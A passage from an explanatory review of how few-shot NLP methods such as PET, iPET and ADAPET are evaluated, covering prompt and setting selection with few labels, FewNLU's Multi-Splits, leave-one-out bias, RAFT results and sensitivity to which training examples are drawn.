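Perez and colleagues also tested prompts on RTE, CB and WiC, again with five training examples, and with only three or four prompts per task. The chosen prompts were generally several points worse than the best, and often worse than average. On CB, the largest GPT-3 model had a 20% chance of losing 15% in accuracy. These three tests are weaker evidence about 32-example learning than the LAMA results, because the researchers did not repeat them with more examples.

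Their other main experiment did use 32 examples. It was on ADAPET, a method that Derek Tam and colleagues developed from PET and that needs no unlabelled text. ADAPET fine-tunes ALBERT to judge whether a label fits an input and to predict hidden words in the input given the label. Its developers chose the prompt, stopping point and other hyperparameters by validation accuracy, so its published score belongs to the tuned setting.

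Perez and colleagues varied two of these settings: when to stop training (after 250, 500, 750 or 1,000 steps) and what share of words to hide (four options), which makes 16 combinations. They kept the first prompt for every task instead of the tuned one. To score a combination by either criterion, they trained eight models on parts of the 32 examples. They then trained a final model on all 32 with the winning combination. They repeated this procedure for FewGLUE and three other draws. The scores are for SuperGLUE's validation sets.

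| Method and settings | CB (accuracy / macro-F1) | RTE | WiC | WSC | Average, 8 tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ADAPET, worst of 16 | 79.5 / 67.3 | 63.2 | 49.0 | 77.2 | 69.4 |
| ADAPET, average of 16 | 85.9 / 74.5 | 70.8 | 51.5 | 82.5 | 73.9 |
| ADAPET, chosen by CV | 83.9 / 69.2 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 83.1 | 73.0 |
| ADAPET, chosen by MDL | 85.7 / 74.8 | 70.4 | 52.2 | 82.0 | 73.4 |
| ADAPET, best of 16 | 89.8 / 79.8 | 76.7 | 54.1 | 86.6 | 77.2 |
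| ADAPET, as published | 89.3 / 86.8 | 76.5 | 54.4 | 81.7 | 77.3 |
| iPET, as published | 92.9 / 92.4 | 74.0 | 52.2 | 80.1 | 76.8 |
| PET, as published | 85.1 / 59.4 | 69.8 | 52.4 | 80.1 | 74.1 |

Both criteria did slightly worse than choosing at random among the 16 combinations. With the best settings, ADAPET averaged 77.2, which is almost exactly its published score and slightly higher than iPET's 76.8. With settings chosen from the 32 examples, it averaged 73.0 or 73.4, depending on the criterion, and scored below both iPET and PET. ADAPET's apparent improvement over the two older methods therefore depended on validation labels.

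PET's advantage over ADAPET is less certain. Perez and colleagues did not rerun PET or iPET, whose scores come from a single draw of training examples, FewGLUE. ADAPET trails PET by about one point, but its own average varied between draws, with a standard deviation of 2.1 with cross-validation and 2.8 with MDL. Zheng and colleagues' later retest under common rules is a better guide to the ranking.

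The best-of-16 row also slightly overstates the method's performance. The best settings are the ones that scored highest on the same items used for the comparison, so some of their advantage is luck. On WiC, for example, all the averages are close to the 50% expected from guessing, yet the best settings reach 54.1% and the worst 49.0%. Much of that spread is probably noise, so no selection method could have closed the whole gap between average and best settings, however many labels it used.

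On WiC and MultiRC, cross-validation needed more than 2,000 to 3,000 examples to choose better-than-average settings for ADAPET, and on BoolQ even 9,000 weren't enough. Perez and colleagues suggest that chance variation in the final training run could hide the benefit of good settings, but they call the analysis preliminary.

### Pooling prompts instead of choosing one

PET largely avoids having to choose a prompt by pooling several patterns. Schick and Schütze had already compared their own patterns with GPT-3's prompts on CB, RTE and MultiRC, where PET averaged 66.6 with their patterns, 63.1 with GPT-3's, and 68.3 with both. Someone using both would not have needed to know which set was better.

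One answer to the complaint about unlabelled text is that PET's ensemble uses none and still did slightly better overall than the final classifier on CB, RTE and MultiRC. But the whole gain came from CB's macro-F1, and so from a handful of neutral items. Without unlabelled text, RTE fell from 69.8 to 66.4, MultiRC hardly changed, and COPA, a fourth task, fell from 95.0 to 90.0. So PET can work without unlabelled text, though it may lose a few points on some tasks. iPET can't work without it.

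Schick and Schütze replied directly to Perez and colleagues in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* (2022). They tested PET on news articles, Yelp reviews and Yahoo questions, with 10 or 100 training examples and five draws of each. They wrote 23 patterns per task, from a bare blank to a full question such as "Is this sentence related to an adverse drug effect?", and later used the question form for medical reports. Full questions worked best on average. PET with all 23 patterns beat the best single pattern, and four patterns came close to the result with all 23.

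Schick and Schütze also added patterns with random words, to imitate prompts that a model fails to understand. The scores hardly changed even when more than half of the patterns were bad. Of the other settings, only the learning rate mattered much, and commonly used values worked well on all three datasets. They also replaced the unlabelled text with thousands of examples generated by GPT-2, and accuracy was nearly always within one point of the accuracy with real text.

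This is good evidence that PET doesn't need a development set for each new task. It doesn't contradict the finding that a handful of examples is too few to pick the best prompt, which Schick and Schütze accept. They used the test labels of the three datasets to learn which patterns and settings work, so their advice to others relies on multi-distribution few-shot learning. None of the three tasks involves entailment, coreference or word sense.

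Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since arrived at a similar solution for image models in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*. They found that the best settings varied even between samples from the same dataset, with the best number of training passes ranging from 15 to 40. Cross-validation was a poor way to choose settings when examples were scarce, so they combined the predictions of models with different settings. On satellite images with one example per class, the combination reached 70.7%, while nine individual settings ranged from 42.5% to 71.0% and averaged 60.0%. Somebody still has to decide which range of settings to include, but that is easier than finding the best setting.

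Another option is to use unlabelled items to choose a prompt. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022) selects prompts with high mutual information, meaning that the model answers individual items confidently but does not give them all the same answer. With the largest GPT-3 model, this method picked a better-than-average prompt on all eight datasets, and the best of 20 on three of them. Across all the models, excluding datasets on which every prompt was weak, it beat the average prompt 83% of the time. That looks much better than the 55% on LAMA, though the tasks and prompts were different.

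Selection using labelled examples may work better for fine-tuning newer models than it did for ADAPET. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) used a method closely related to MDL selection, which tests the model on each example before adding it to the training set. They tried it on 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems that were difficult for language models in 2022, with 30 examples per task and 15 combinations of settings.

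The 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, scored 52.8% when fine-tuned with settings chosen separately for each task. The single combination of settings with the best average test score gave 49.8% under the same training procedure and 53.2% under ordinary training. The uncertainty is about two points either way. So 30 examples were roughly as useful for choosing settings as a large number of test labels. But this is an easier standard than that of Perez and colleagues, who compared their choices with the best settings for each task.

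### RAFT

Hidden test labels make it much harder to tune a method to the test set by accident. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with hidden test labels, built from 11 text classification tasks that people needed done. One task is to decide whether a sentence from a medical report concerns a harmful drug effect, and another is to sort messages to a bank into 77 categories. Each task has 50 labelled examples, because users of Elicit, a tool that sorts texts for researchers, were willing to label about that many. Alex and colleagues drew the examples at random without balancing the labels, and they provide no development set.

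RAFT lets participants use unlabelled test items, train on other datasets and even search the web. It withholds the test labels and scores submissions only once a week, so that people learn little from repeated attempts. However, the labels for nine of the 11 datasets are publicly available, and Alex and colleagues rely on the effort of finding them and on people's honesty to prevent their use.

Schick and Schütze ran PET on RAFT with four patterns per task and settings based mainly on their three earlier datasets. The scores are macro-F1, averaged over the 11 tasks:

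| | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---:|
| GPT-3, in-context learning | 62.7 |
| SetFit, another fine-tuning method | 66.9 |
| PET | 69.6 |
| Crowdworkers | 73.5 |

The researchers could usually notice problems without test labels. On a task about unfair terms of service, for example, the model gave the same answer to every item, and doubling the number of training steps fixed this. The RAFT results therefore show that PET can beat a much larger model on new tasks without being tuned on their test labels. This is direct evidence against the strongest reading of Perez and colleagues, that few-shot success disappears without the extra labels.

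Schick and Schütze also report that PET came close to human performance on seven of the 11 tasks. The result means little for one of the seven, selecting papers for a research review. In that task, 49 of the 50 training examples had the same label, and PET's score of 49.3 is what a program gets by always giving the most common answer. Crowdworkers scored lower, at 46.8. On hate speech, PET scored 48.3, compared with 72.2 for people and 52.6 for GPT-3.

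On RAFT, PET's final classifier trained on the unlabelled test items. The rules allow this, but a company classifying future messages couldn't do it. RAFT has only one draw of 50 examples per task, so nobody can tell how much of PET's lead depends on that draw. Because the test labels are hidden, Schick and Schütze couldn't find out which of their design choices mattered. They also note that, in practice, a user with 50 labelled examples and no test set can't know how well PET works on their own task.

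RAFT also doesn't show how much earlier tuning contributed to PET's SuperGLUE scores, since the tasks are different. The same is true for T-Few, which Liu and colleagues also submitted to RAFT. T-Few beat the previous best score by about six points and was the first method to exceed the human baseline. RAFT was not used to design T-Few, so this result is much cleaner than T-Few's scores on RTE or CB. But T-Few starts from T0, a model already trained on a large mixture of labelled tasks.

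### Reporting rules and current practice

Perez and colleagues end with four rules for anyone who claims true few-shot learning:

- Report every prompt and setting you considered, and how you chose between them.
- Count all the labelled examples that influenced any decision, including decisions about the model or the training method.
- Once you have settled on a method, go straight to the test set without checking the validation set first. Report how many times you ran the test, ideally once.
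- Do not reuse settings that someone else tuned on the same benchmark. Choose them again with the few examples you have.

The last rule is the hardest to follow, since nearly everything people know about fine-tuning on SuperGLUE comes from its labels. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude almost any experienced researcher. Perez and colleagues acknowledge the rules are strict and suggest benchmarks may have to enforce them by keeping large test sets private.

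No one seems to have counted how many papers follow the rules, but recent work suggests that practice is mixed. Work on prompt optimisation, in which a program repeatedly rewrites a prompt to raise its score, has followed the second rule best. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* that most such methods assume labelled data, and they offer one that relies on a language model's judgements instead. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) reports using up to 200 training and 300 validation examples. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) divides 100 to 300 labelled examples equally between finding errors and choosing prompts, and uses a separate test set only at the end. The last two papers are open about their tuning, and neither claims to use only a few labels.

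Researchers have followed the first rule less consistently. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (2025) examined studies that compare training datasets by fine-tuning models on them, and found that researchers often chose settings arbitrarily and without explanation. Different choices could reverse the conclusions. Bornschein and colleagues also criticise earlier work for often tuning on large held-out sets. Their own results partly share the problem, because for plain in-context learning they report whichever number of examples gave the best result. This favours the method they are arguing against.

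The old habit of using labelled data beyond the training examples is easiest to see in research on models that match images with text, where training sets usually have 1 to 16 labelled images per class. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (2026) observes that the standard test procedure "quietly assumes labelled data beyond the K shots", where K is the number of training images per class. *LE-GDA* (2026) points to an earlier method whose published code chose a setting on the same 50,000 images that it used for the final score. *LE-GDA* uses separate images for the two steps, ten per class for choosing settings and 40 for scoring. But in its smallest test the model trains on one image per class, so choosing the settings uses ten times as many labelled images as training does.

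## Dividing the labelled examples into training and development sets

Someone with only 32 labelled examples has to take any development set from those 32. Every example held back for comparing prompts is one fewer to train on, and a comparison on only a few examples is unreliable. Suppose one prompt gives the right answer on 80% of items and another on 70%. If their errors are independent and we break ties at random, comparing them on 8 examples picks the better prompt about 67% of the time. Using 16 examples raises this only to about 74% and leaves eight fewer for training.

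One option is to fix the settings in advance and train on all the labelled examples, as Schick and Schütze did. Zheng and colleagues tried this in FewNLU with 64 labelled RTE examples and DeBERTa, a larger masked model than ALBERT. With the settings that had worked for ALBERT, PET averaged 67.4% over five patterns. Hand-picked settings raised the average to 70.4%. The choice of pattern mattered far more. With the fixed settings, scores ranged from 61.1% for the worst pattern to 80.3% for the best, and there is no way to tell which patterns are better without a development set.

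### The FewNLU procedure

FewNLU therefore sets some labels aside and repeats the division several times:

1. Divide the labelled examples into a training part and a development part, K times.
2. For every combination of settings, train K models, one per division, and score each on its own development part.
3. Average the K development scores and choose the combination with the highest average.
4. To evaluate a method, score the K models with the winning combination on the test set, and report the mean and standard deviation. To get the best model for practical use, train again on all the labelled examples with that combination.

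For RTE, the search covered six patterns, two learning rates, two limits on the number of training steps and two frequencies of checking the development set. That makes 48 combinations, or 192 training runs when each is repeated on four divisions of the examples. At 45 minutes per run, the time Schick and Schütze needed to train a PET model, this would take six days.

The two options in step 4 give different results. The first option gives a test score for models trained on only part of the labelled data.

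Zheng and colleagues used three criteria to compare ways of dividing the examples. The first is how well the chosen settings perform on the test set, and the second is the correlation between development and test scores across all settings. The third is stability, meaning how little the first two change when K changes.

They measured the correlation with Spearman's coefficient, which compares rankings:

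ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of settings, and d is the difference between a setting's rank on the development set and its rank on the test set. The coefficient is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Two invented cases with five settings show what it can miss:

| Development rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | ρ |
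|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Test rank, case A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Test rank, case B | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.0 |

In case A the correlation is high, but the setting that scores best on the development set ranks only third on the test set. In case B the correlation is zero, but the chosen setting is also the best on the test set. A high correlation makes a good choice more likely, but doesn't guarantee one on any particular task.

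### Six ways to divide 32 examples

The table shows what each strategy does with 32 labels and four runs.

| Strategy | Training examples per run | Development examples per run |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 24 | 8 |
| Minimum description length (MDL) | 16, 20, 24, then 28 | 4 |
| Bagging | 16, of which about 13 are different | about 19 |
| Random sampling | 16 | 16, of which about 8 are also in the training set |
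| Model-informed splitting | depends on the data | depends on the data |
| Multi-Splits | 16 | 16 |

In this version of MDL, unlike the one Perez and colleagues used, half of the examples always belong to the training set. Only the other half ever serve as development examples, so the whole comparison depends on 16 labels.

Bagging draws the training examples with replacement, so it can pick the same one twice. The examples it never picks form the development set. Random sampling draws the two sets separately, so the model has already trained on about half of the development examples and may have memorised their answers.

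Model-informed splitting makes the training and development sets as unlike each other as possible. BERT converts each example into a list of numbers, and a clustering program groups the examples by these numbers into two sets of similar ones. The model trains on one set and is scored on the other.

Multi-Splits, which Zheng and colleagues proposed, shuffles the examples before each run and splits them evenly into training and development sets. It tries K of the roughly 601 million ways to pick 16 examples out of 32. The advantage is that K can grow without changing the sizes of the two sets. In cross-validation, raising K from 4 to 16 would leave only two development examples per run.

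### Results with 64 labels

Zheng and colleagues ran their main comparison using PET with DeBERTa on every SuperGLUE task except ReCoRD. They used 64 labelled examples per task, so all the sizes in the table above double.

| Strategy | Average test score | Mean correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Multi-Splits | 79.0 | 0.72 |
| Cross-validation | 78.7 | 0.44 |
| Bagging | 77.6 | 0.67 |
| MDL | 77.0 | 0.37 |
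| Random sampling | 76.9 | 0.61 |
| Model-informed splitting | 75.4 | 0.57 |

The evidence for Multi-Splits is much stronger on the correlation between development and test scores than on the test scores themselves. Its average test score is only 0.3 points higher than that of cross-validation. It scored higher on four tasks and lower on three, and on most tasks the standard deviation across the four runs was between one and five points. Multi-Splits had the highest correlation only on CB and WSC, but it did reasonably well on every task, with a low of 0.40 on WSC. Cross-validation had a correlation of −0.05 on BoolQ, so its development scores there did not predict its test scores.

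Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of development data. Over four runs, Multi-Splits scores each combination of settings on 128 answers, cross-validation on 64 and MDL on 32. Many of the 128 answers are for the same examples, so these counts overstate the advantage of Multi-Splits. Multi-Splits trains on only 32 examples per run, compared with 48 for cross-validation. Since cross-validation's extra training data didn't help, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of choosing good settings limits few-shot performance more than the shortage of training examples does.

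The criteria can rank methods differently. On RTE, cross-validation had a higher correlation than MDL (0.86 versus 0.78), but its chosen settings scored lower on the test set (77.8% versus 83.9%).

To test stability, Zheng and colleagues varied K, the number of runs, from 2 to 16 on BoolQ, RTE and COPA. Multi-Splits was the least sensitive to K. Its scores on COPA varied a lot with two runs but less with more. Cross-validation and MDL did not reliably become more stable as K increased.

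### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out is the extreme form of cross-validation, in which each fold is a single example. It leaves nearly everything for training, so it seems ideal when labels are scarce. But it did badly on the three tasks on which Zheng and colleagues tried it, again with 64 labels:

| | BoolQ | RTE | WiC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Test score, Multi-Splits | 82.7 | 79.4 | 67.2 |
| Test score, cross-validation | 82.7 | 77.8 | 64.4 |
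| Test score, leave-one-out | 80.2 | 63.9 | 62.4 |
| Correlation, Multi-Splits | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Correlation, cross-validation | −0.05 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Correlation, leave-one-out | −0.80 | −0.51 | 0.20 |

Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of scoring a model on a single example. That doesn't fully explain the results, because random choices should give correlations near zero, whereas on BoolQ and RTE the settings that looked best tended to be among the worst.

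Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, describe an error that could produce negative correlations. Suppose we have 64 examples, half labelled entailment and half not_entailment. If we hold out an entailment example, the training set has 31 entailment examples and 32 not_entailment examples. A model that always predicts the most common training label will answer not_entailment and be wrong. If we hold out a not_entailment example, entailment becomes the most common label, and the model is wrong again. Its leave-one-out accuracy is 0%, although it would get about 50% on a balanced test set.

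Real models also lean towards the average label when they are unsure, so leave-one-out underrates them. Austin and colleagues demonstrated this with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on random data from which it could learn nothing. The classifier should have ranked a positive example above a negative one half the time, but under leave-one-out it did so only 23% of the time. Regularisation keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The figure fell to 0% with the strongest regularisation and was 48% with the weakest. Choosing settings by leave-one-out would therefore favour too little regularisation, which is particularly harmful with little data.

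To remedy this, they drop one more training example each time, picked at random from those with the opposite label, so that the label balance stays constant. On 49 real datasets, cut down to 50 examples each, this raised the median from 0.74 to 0.81. Dividing the examples into larger folds with the same label balance also works.

Austin and colleagues did not study language models, so it is unknown whether this explains the FewNLU results. The choice of when to stop training could also explain them. FewNLU apparently checks the model on the development set dozens of times during training and keeps the best version. With only one development example, almost any model will get it right at some check, and a model whose predictions fluctuate during training has more chances to do so than a steady one.

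### Results with 32 labels

Zheng and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with 32 labels and state that the number of labelled examples does not affect their conclusion. This is true of the correlations, but not of the test scores:

| Task | Score, cross-validation | Score, Multi-Splits | Correlation, cross-validation | Correlation, Multi-Splits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BoolQ | 77.3 | 78.1 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
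| RTE | 75.6 | 79.4 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| WiC | 55.6 | 61.7 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| CB | 85.0 | 77.0 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| MultiRC | 60.4 | 59.8 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| WSC | 78.4 | 74.5 | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| COPA | 90.0 | 84.8 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| **Average** | **74.6** | **73.6** | **0.31** | **0.57** |

MDL came last on both measures, with an average score of 69.8 and a correlation of 0.24.

With 32 labels, cross-validation's average score is one point higher than that of Multi-Splits. This may be because cross-validation trains on 24 examples and Multi-Splits on 16, and each example matters more at this size. Going from 64 labels to 32 lowered the score of Multi-Splits by 5.4 points and that of cross-validation by 4.1.

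But cross-validation's lead comes entirely from CB. On the other six tasks, Multi-Splits is ahead by 73.1 to 72.9. Cross-validation's correlation on CB was only 0.09, so its high score there can't be due to good choices. It may have been luck, since CB's macro-F1 had a standard deviation of 13 to 15 points across the four runs. It may also reflect the training sets, because a draw of 32 CB examples contains only about two neutral ones, and Multi-Splits trains on half of the draw. The results with 32 labels don't establish that either strategy leads to higher scores.

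The comparison also uses the first option in step 4. Someone with only 32 labels would take the second option and retrain on all of them, which removes cross-validation's advantage in training data. However, settings chosen with 16 training examples may not suit 32. Luo and colleagues raise the same objection to cross-validation in their work on image models, because holding out a fold changes the number of examples per class, which can change the best settings.

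### Retesting the published methods

Zheng and colleagues then used Multi-Splits to retest several methods under the same rules. Besides PET, iPET and ADAPET, they included P-tuning, which replaces some of the words in a pattern with numbers that it adjusts during training, and FlipDA, which adds automatically generated examples to the training set. These are the scores with ALBERT:

| Method | RTE, published | RTE, retest | WiC, published | WiC, retest | COPA, published | COPA, retest |
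|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PET | 69.8 | 72.8 | 52.4 | 53.9 | 95.0 | 81.75 |
| iPET | 74.0 | 72.4 | 52.2 | 54.8 | 95.0 | 84.0 |
| ADAPET | 76.5 | 74.3 | 54.4 | 58.1 | 89.0 | 81.75 |
| P-tuning | 76.5 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 55.5 | 87.0 | 85.25 |
| FlipDA | 70.7 | 70.9 | 54.1 | 57.2 | 89.2 | 87.5 |

ADAPET had scored higher than P-tuning on COPA and lower on WiC, but the retest reversed both rankings. Zheng and colleagues conclude that earlier papers generally overestimated performance on RTE and COPA. Every COPA score in the table fell, but on RTE three scores fell and two rose. The clearest case of overestimation on RTE is P-tuning, which lost 13 points.

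PET's score on COPA appears to fall just as sharply, but the retest ran PET with a single pattern and no unlabelled text. In Schick and Schütze's tests, leaving out the unlabelled text had already lowered the score to 90.0. COPA's validation set has only 100 items, and the four retest runs had a standard deviation of 4.0. iPET's published score of 95.0 is PET's score reused.

The retest also uses more than 32 labels. Each model trains on 32 labelled examples, as Zheng and colleagues say, but their scores for PET with DeBERTa are identical on every task to the Multi-Splits scores from the experiment with 64 labels. The 32 training examples therefore come with 32 development examples. The total is twice as many labels as PET originally had, but fewer than ADAPET had with SuperGLUE's validation labels.

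In one variant of iPET, models with different divisions of the examples label text for one another. This makes fuller use of the 64 labels, because an example in one model's development set may have helped to train the others. With DeBERTa, this variant averaged 81.4, compared with 78.9 when all the labelling came from models with the same division. Part of the gain may come from the additional labels.

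ADAPET regained the lead over PET that it had lost in the experiment by Perez and colleagues. With ALBERT and 64 labels, ADAPET averaged 74.4 and PET averaged 70.7, but about 2.6 of those 3.7 points came from CB. With DeBERTa, both averaged 79.0, and P-tuning and FlipDA were at most 1.4 points ahead. The advantage of prompts over a new classification layer was much more consistent. PET beat ordinary fine-tuning by 17 points with ALBERT and 19 with DeBERTa.

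Zheng and colleagues also tried combinations of the methods and reported the best one for each task. The best combinations averaged 85.4, only 2.9 points below a fully trained RoBERTa, an older and smaller masked model. Zheng and colleagues seem to have picked them from dozens of combinations by test score, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

They also compared using the best pattern with pooling several. iPET labelled 1,000 texts using either models for all the patterns or models for only the pattern that did best on the development sets. After one round, RTE accuracy was 65.1% with all the patterns and 79.4% with the best one. On WiC the scores were 60.1% and 64.2%. This conflicts with Schick and Schütze's later finding that pooling works about as well as the best pattern. However, Schick and Schütze used different tasks, and on RTE most of the patterns were poor, so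 pooling gave the good one little weight. When the patterns differ this much, it seems worth using 32 labels to find the best one.

### What remains arbitrary

Zheng and colleagues leave open how to decide which settings to search. Searching more options can make the selection worse, because each option is another chance for a lucky development score. When they varied how often they evaluated on the development set, the standard deviation of RTE's scores was 3.0 points on the development set but only 0.5 on the test set. They recommend searching at least the patterns.

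Luo and colleagues pool a grid of settings. Their results hardly changed whether neighbouring learning rates in the grid differed by a factor of 3, 5 or 10. But they found the centre of the grid using labelled data from a separate dataset, so the method still depends on somebody having tuned a similar task.

The split ratio is arbitrary too. Zheng and colleagues used only equal halves for Multi-Splits, so we can't tell whether its better correlations come from the larger development sets or from the repeated shuffling. Testing Multi-Splits with 24 training and 8 development examples would separate these two explanations. If larger development sets are the reason, two-fold cross-validation, which also trains on 16 examples and tests on 16, should do about as well with the same number of runs.

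Researchers must also choose what to measure on the development set. Accuracy treats a correct answer given a probability of 0.51 the same as one given 0.99, while the loss distinguishes them, so the loss should be more informative when examples are few. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, found some support for this on tabular data. When a hyperparameter search ended on a worse setting than one it had already found, the drop in performance was typically less than half as large if the search used the loss instead of accuracy.

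For language models, however, the evidence is against choosing a checkpoint by its loss. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), which trained models to act as agents, found that the loss was lowest after the first pass through the training data in 10 of 11 runs. The highest success rate always came in the third pass or later, so choosing by the loss would have lowered the success rate by 2.1 to 6.7 points.

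### When choosing is worth the labels

Schneider and colleagues also measured how often a search for better settings backfires. They tracked the setting with the best validation score so far and checked whether an earlier leader would have done better on new data. Suppose the first setting has an error rate of 30% on new data, a later leader 25%, and the final choice 31%. The final choice is 6 points worse than the best leader, which was 5 points better than the first setting, so the relative overtuning is 6/5, or 1.2. A value above 1 means the final choice is worse than the first setting.

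This happened in about 10% of the searches, and about 60% showed no overtuning. These figures exclude searches in which tuning brought almost no improvement. Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times lowered the odds of overtuning by about 38% compared with a single split, which supports the idea behind Multi-Splits. But the smallest datasets in that comparison had 500 examples, and none of the experiments resembled fine-tuning a language model on 32 examples.

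Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a development set helps in deciding when to stop training. They fine-tuned language models on mathematics problems, saved a copy every 25 steps, and chose the copy that answered the most validation questions correctly. Choosing with about 310 validation questions instead of 32 raised test accuracy by 0.32 points, but the chosen copy was still only 0.01 points better on average than the last one. Choosing with 32 questions was therefore about 0.3 points worse than keeping the last copy. On commonsense questions, it was about 0.8 points worse.

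Chang and colleagues also showed that such a choice can easily seem to work better than it does. When they picked the copy that scored best on half of the test items, it beat the last copy by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

Whether it is worth setting aside labelled examples for a development set therefore depends on how much the candidates differ. Within a single training run by Chang and colleagues, the best and worst copies typically differed by 3.5 points, too little for 32 examples to detect reliably. The RTE patterns differed by up to 19 points. Differences of intermediate size are easy to miss. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts for checking whether evidence supports a claim both got 16 of 24 development examples right, but differed by 8.3 points on 120 new ones.

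Choosing from many candidates with a small development set can make results worse. *The Sample Complexity of Parameter-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) compared 577 candidates for an image classifier, including the untrained model. With 32 or fewer validation images per class, the usual method of picking the candidate with the best score did worse than the untrained model. A more cautious rule that accounts for how far each candidate has moved from the original model avoided this. But a cautious method can also miss improvements. In *LAMP* (2026), a search with one validation image per class fell back on the simple baseline in 19 of 20 cases on satellite images, although the full validation set led to gains of 5 to 7 points.

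Some researchers try to avoid giving up training examples for validation. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) retrieves related images from outside sources and validates on them, leaving all the task's labelled images for training. The retrieved images differ from the task's images, so training on the task tends to lower performance on them, and the method has to balance performance on both. For a language task such as RTE, this would mean validating settings on other entailment data, which again raises the question of whether those labels count towards the 32 examples.

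Another approach is to choose which items to label. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) looks for the questions whose answers would reveal the most about which of several finished models is best. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) does this for questions that arrive one at a time, and identified the best model with up to 72% fewer labels than the best competing method. Someone with a new task and time to label 32 items could use the same idea to compare prompts. The idea doesn't help with FewGLUE, whose 32 labelled examples were already chosen at random.

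## How much the score depends on which examples are drawn

Schick and Schütze repeated the FewGLUE recipe with two other random seeds to find out how much PET's scores depend on which examples are drawn. They trained PET on each of the three sets for CB, RTE and MultiRC. They scored the ensemble directly on the validation sets, without distilling it into a final classifier, so that the unlabelled texts could not affect the results.

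| Training examples | CB (accuracy / macro-F1) | RTE | MultiRC (exact match / F1) | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FewGLUE | 83.9 / 76.2 | 66.4 | 38.9 / 76.2 | 68.0 |
| Second draw | 82.1 / 57.4 | 61.4 | 39.2 / 77.9 | 63.2 |
| Third draw | 87.5 / 84.0 | 61.4 | 34.7 / 76.3 | 67.6 |
| GPT-3, for comparison | 82.1 / 57.2 | 72.9 | 32.5 / 74.8 | 65.4 |

On RTE, the best and worst draws differ by five points, or 14 of the 277 answers. On CB, the accuracies differ by only three answers out of 56, but macro-F1 ranges from 57.4 to 84.0. With the second draw, PET almost certainly missed all five neutral items in the validation set. The average was 4.8 points lower with the second draw than with FewGLUE, and CB accounts for about 3.4 of those points.

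PET had its highest average on FewGLUE, the set that everyone else went on to use. This had a one in three chance of happening by luck, so it isn't suspicious, but the FewGLUE result overstates PET's performance a little. Over the three draws, PET averaged 66.3, slightly above GPT-3's 65.4. On the second draw alone, PET scored below GPT-3 on these three tasks.

The test doesn't fully separate the effect of the draw from randomness in training, which would make even two ensembles trained on the same 32 examples differ slightly. Pooling a dozen models for RTE should remove most of that noise, but Schick and Schütze don't report retraining an ensemble on the same examples to check.

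### Why GPT-3 seemed less sensitive

Schick and Schütze suspected that GPT-3's score varies less than PET's with the choice of examples because GPT-3 gains less from them, and the scores offer some support for this. Going from one example to 32 raised GPT-3's scores only slightly on most tasks and lowered its score on ReCoRD. PET's gain over an ALBERT model that had seen no labelled examples was much larger.

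That comparison favours PET because PET's gain is measured from zero examples and GPT-3's from one. Schick and Schütze did not use GPT-3's zero-example scores because some were far below random guessing (0.0% on WiC) and would have exaggerated GPT-3's gain.

Their explanation must be right in the extreme case, since a model that ignores its examples gets the same score with any draw. But scores can vary widely between draws even when the average gain from the examples is small. If half of all draws raise accuracy by ten points and the other half lower it by eight, the average gain is one point, but accuracy differs by 18 points depending on the draw.

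PET's own results don't show a simple link between gain and spread either. The table compares PET without labelled examples to its average over the three draws:

| Metric | No examples | Average of three draws | Gain | Best minus worst draw |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CB accuracy | 33.5 | 84.5 | 51.0 | 5.4 |
| MultiRC exact match | 3.9 | 37.6 | 33.7 | 4.5 |
| RTE accuracy | 55.0 | 63.1 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

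RTE gained the least by far, but its score varied about as much across the three draws as the others did. This suggests that sensitivity to the choice of examples does not simply grow with the gain, though three draws are too few to be sure.

The way OpenAI tested GPT-3 offers a simpler explanation. On six of the eight tasks, each test item had its own random draw. Suppose half of all possible draws would give GPT-3 an accuracy of 80% on RTE, and the other half 60%. A researcher who uses one fixed draw will get about 80% or about 60%, depending on luck. With a new draw for each of the 277 validation items, the share of good draws will be close to a half, with a standard deviation of

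√(0.5 × 0.5 / 277) ≈ 0.03

Good draws score 20 points higher, but luck with the draws shifts the expected score by only about 0.6 points. Someone who repeated the test would get about 70% each time and might wrongly conclude that the choice of examples hardly matters.

This doesn't apply to WSC and MultiRC, where GPT-3 had one fixed draw. To properly measure how sensitive GPT-3 is to the choice of examples, someone would have to test it on many fixed draws, one at a time. Researchers have since done this with other models and found that in-context learning generally depends on which examples are drawn.

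### Why some draws work better than others

The simplest reason the score varies between draws is that a draw can contain too few or no examples of a label. About a third of CB draws have this problem with neutral items. Balancing the labels solves it but leaves several other problems.

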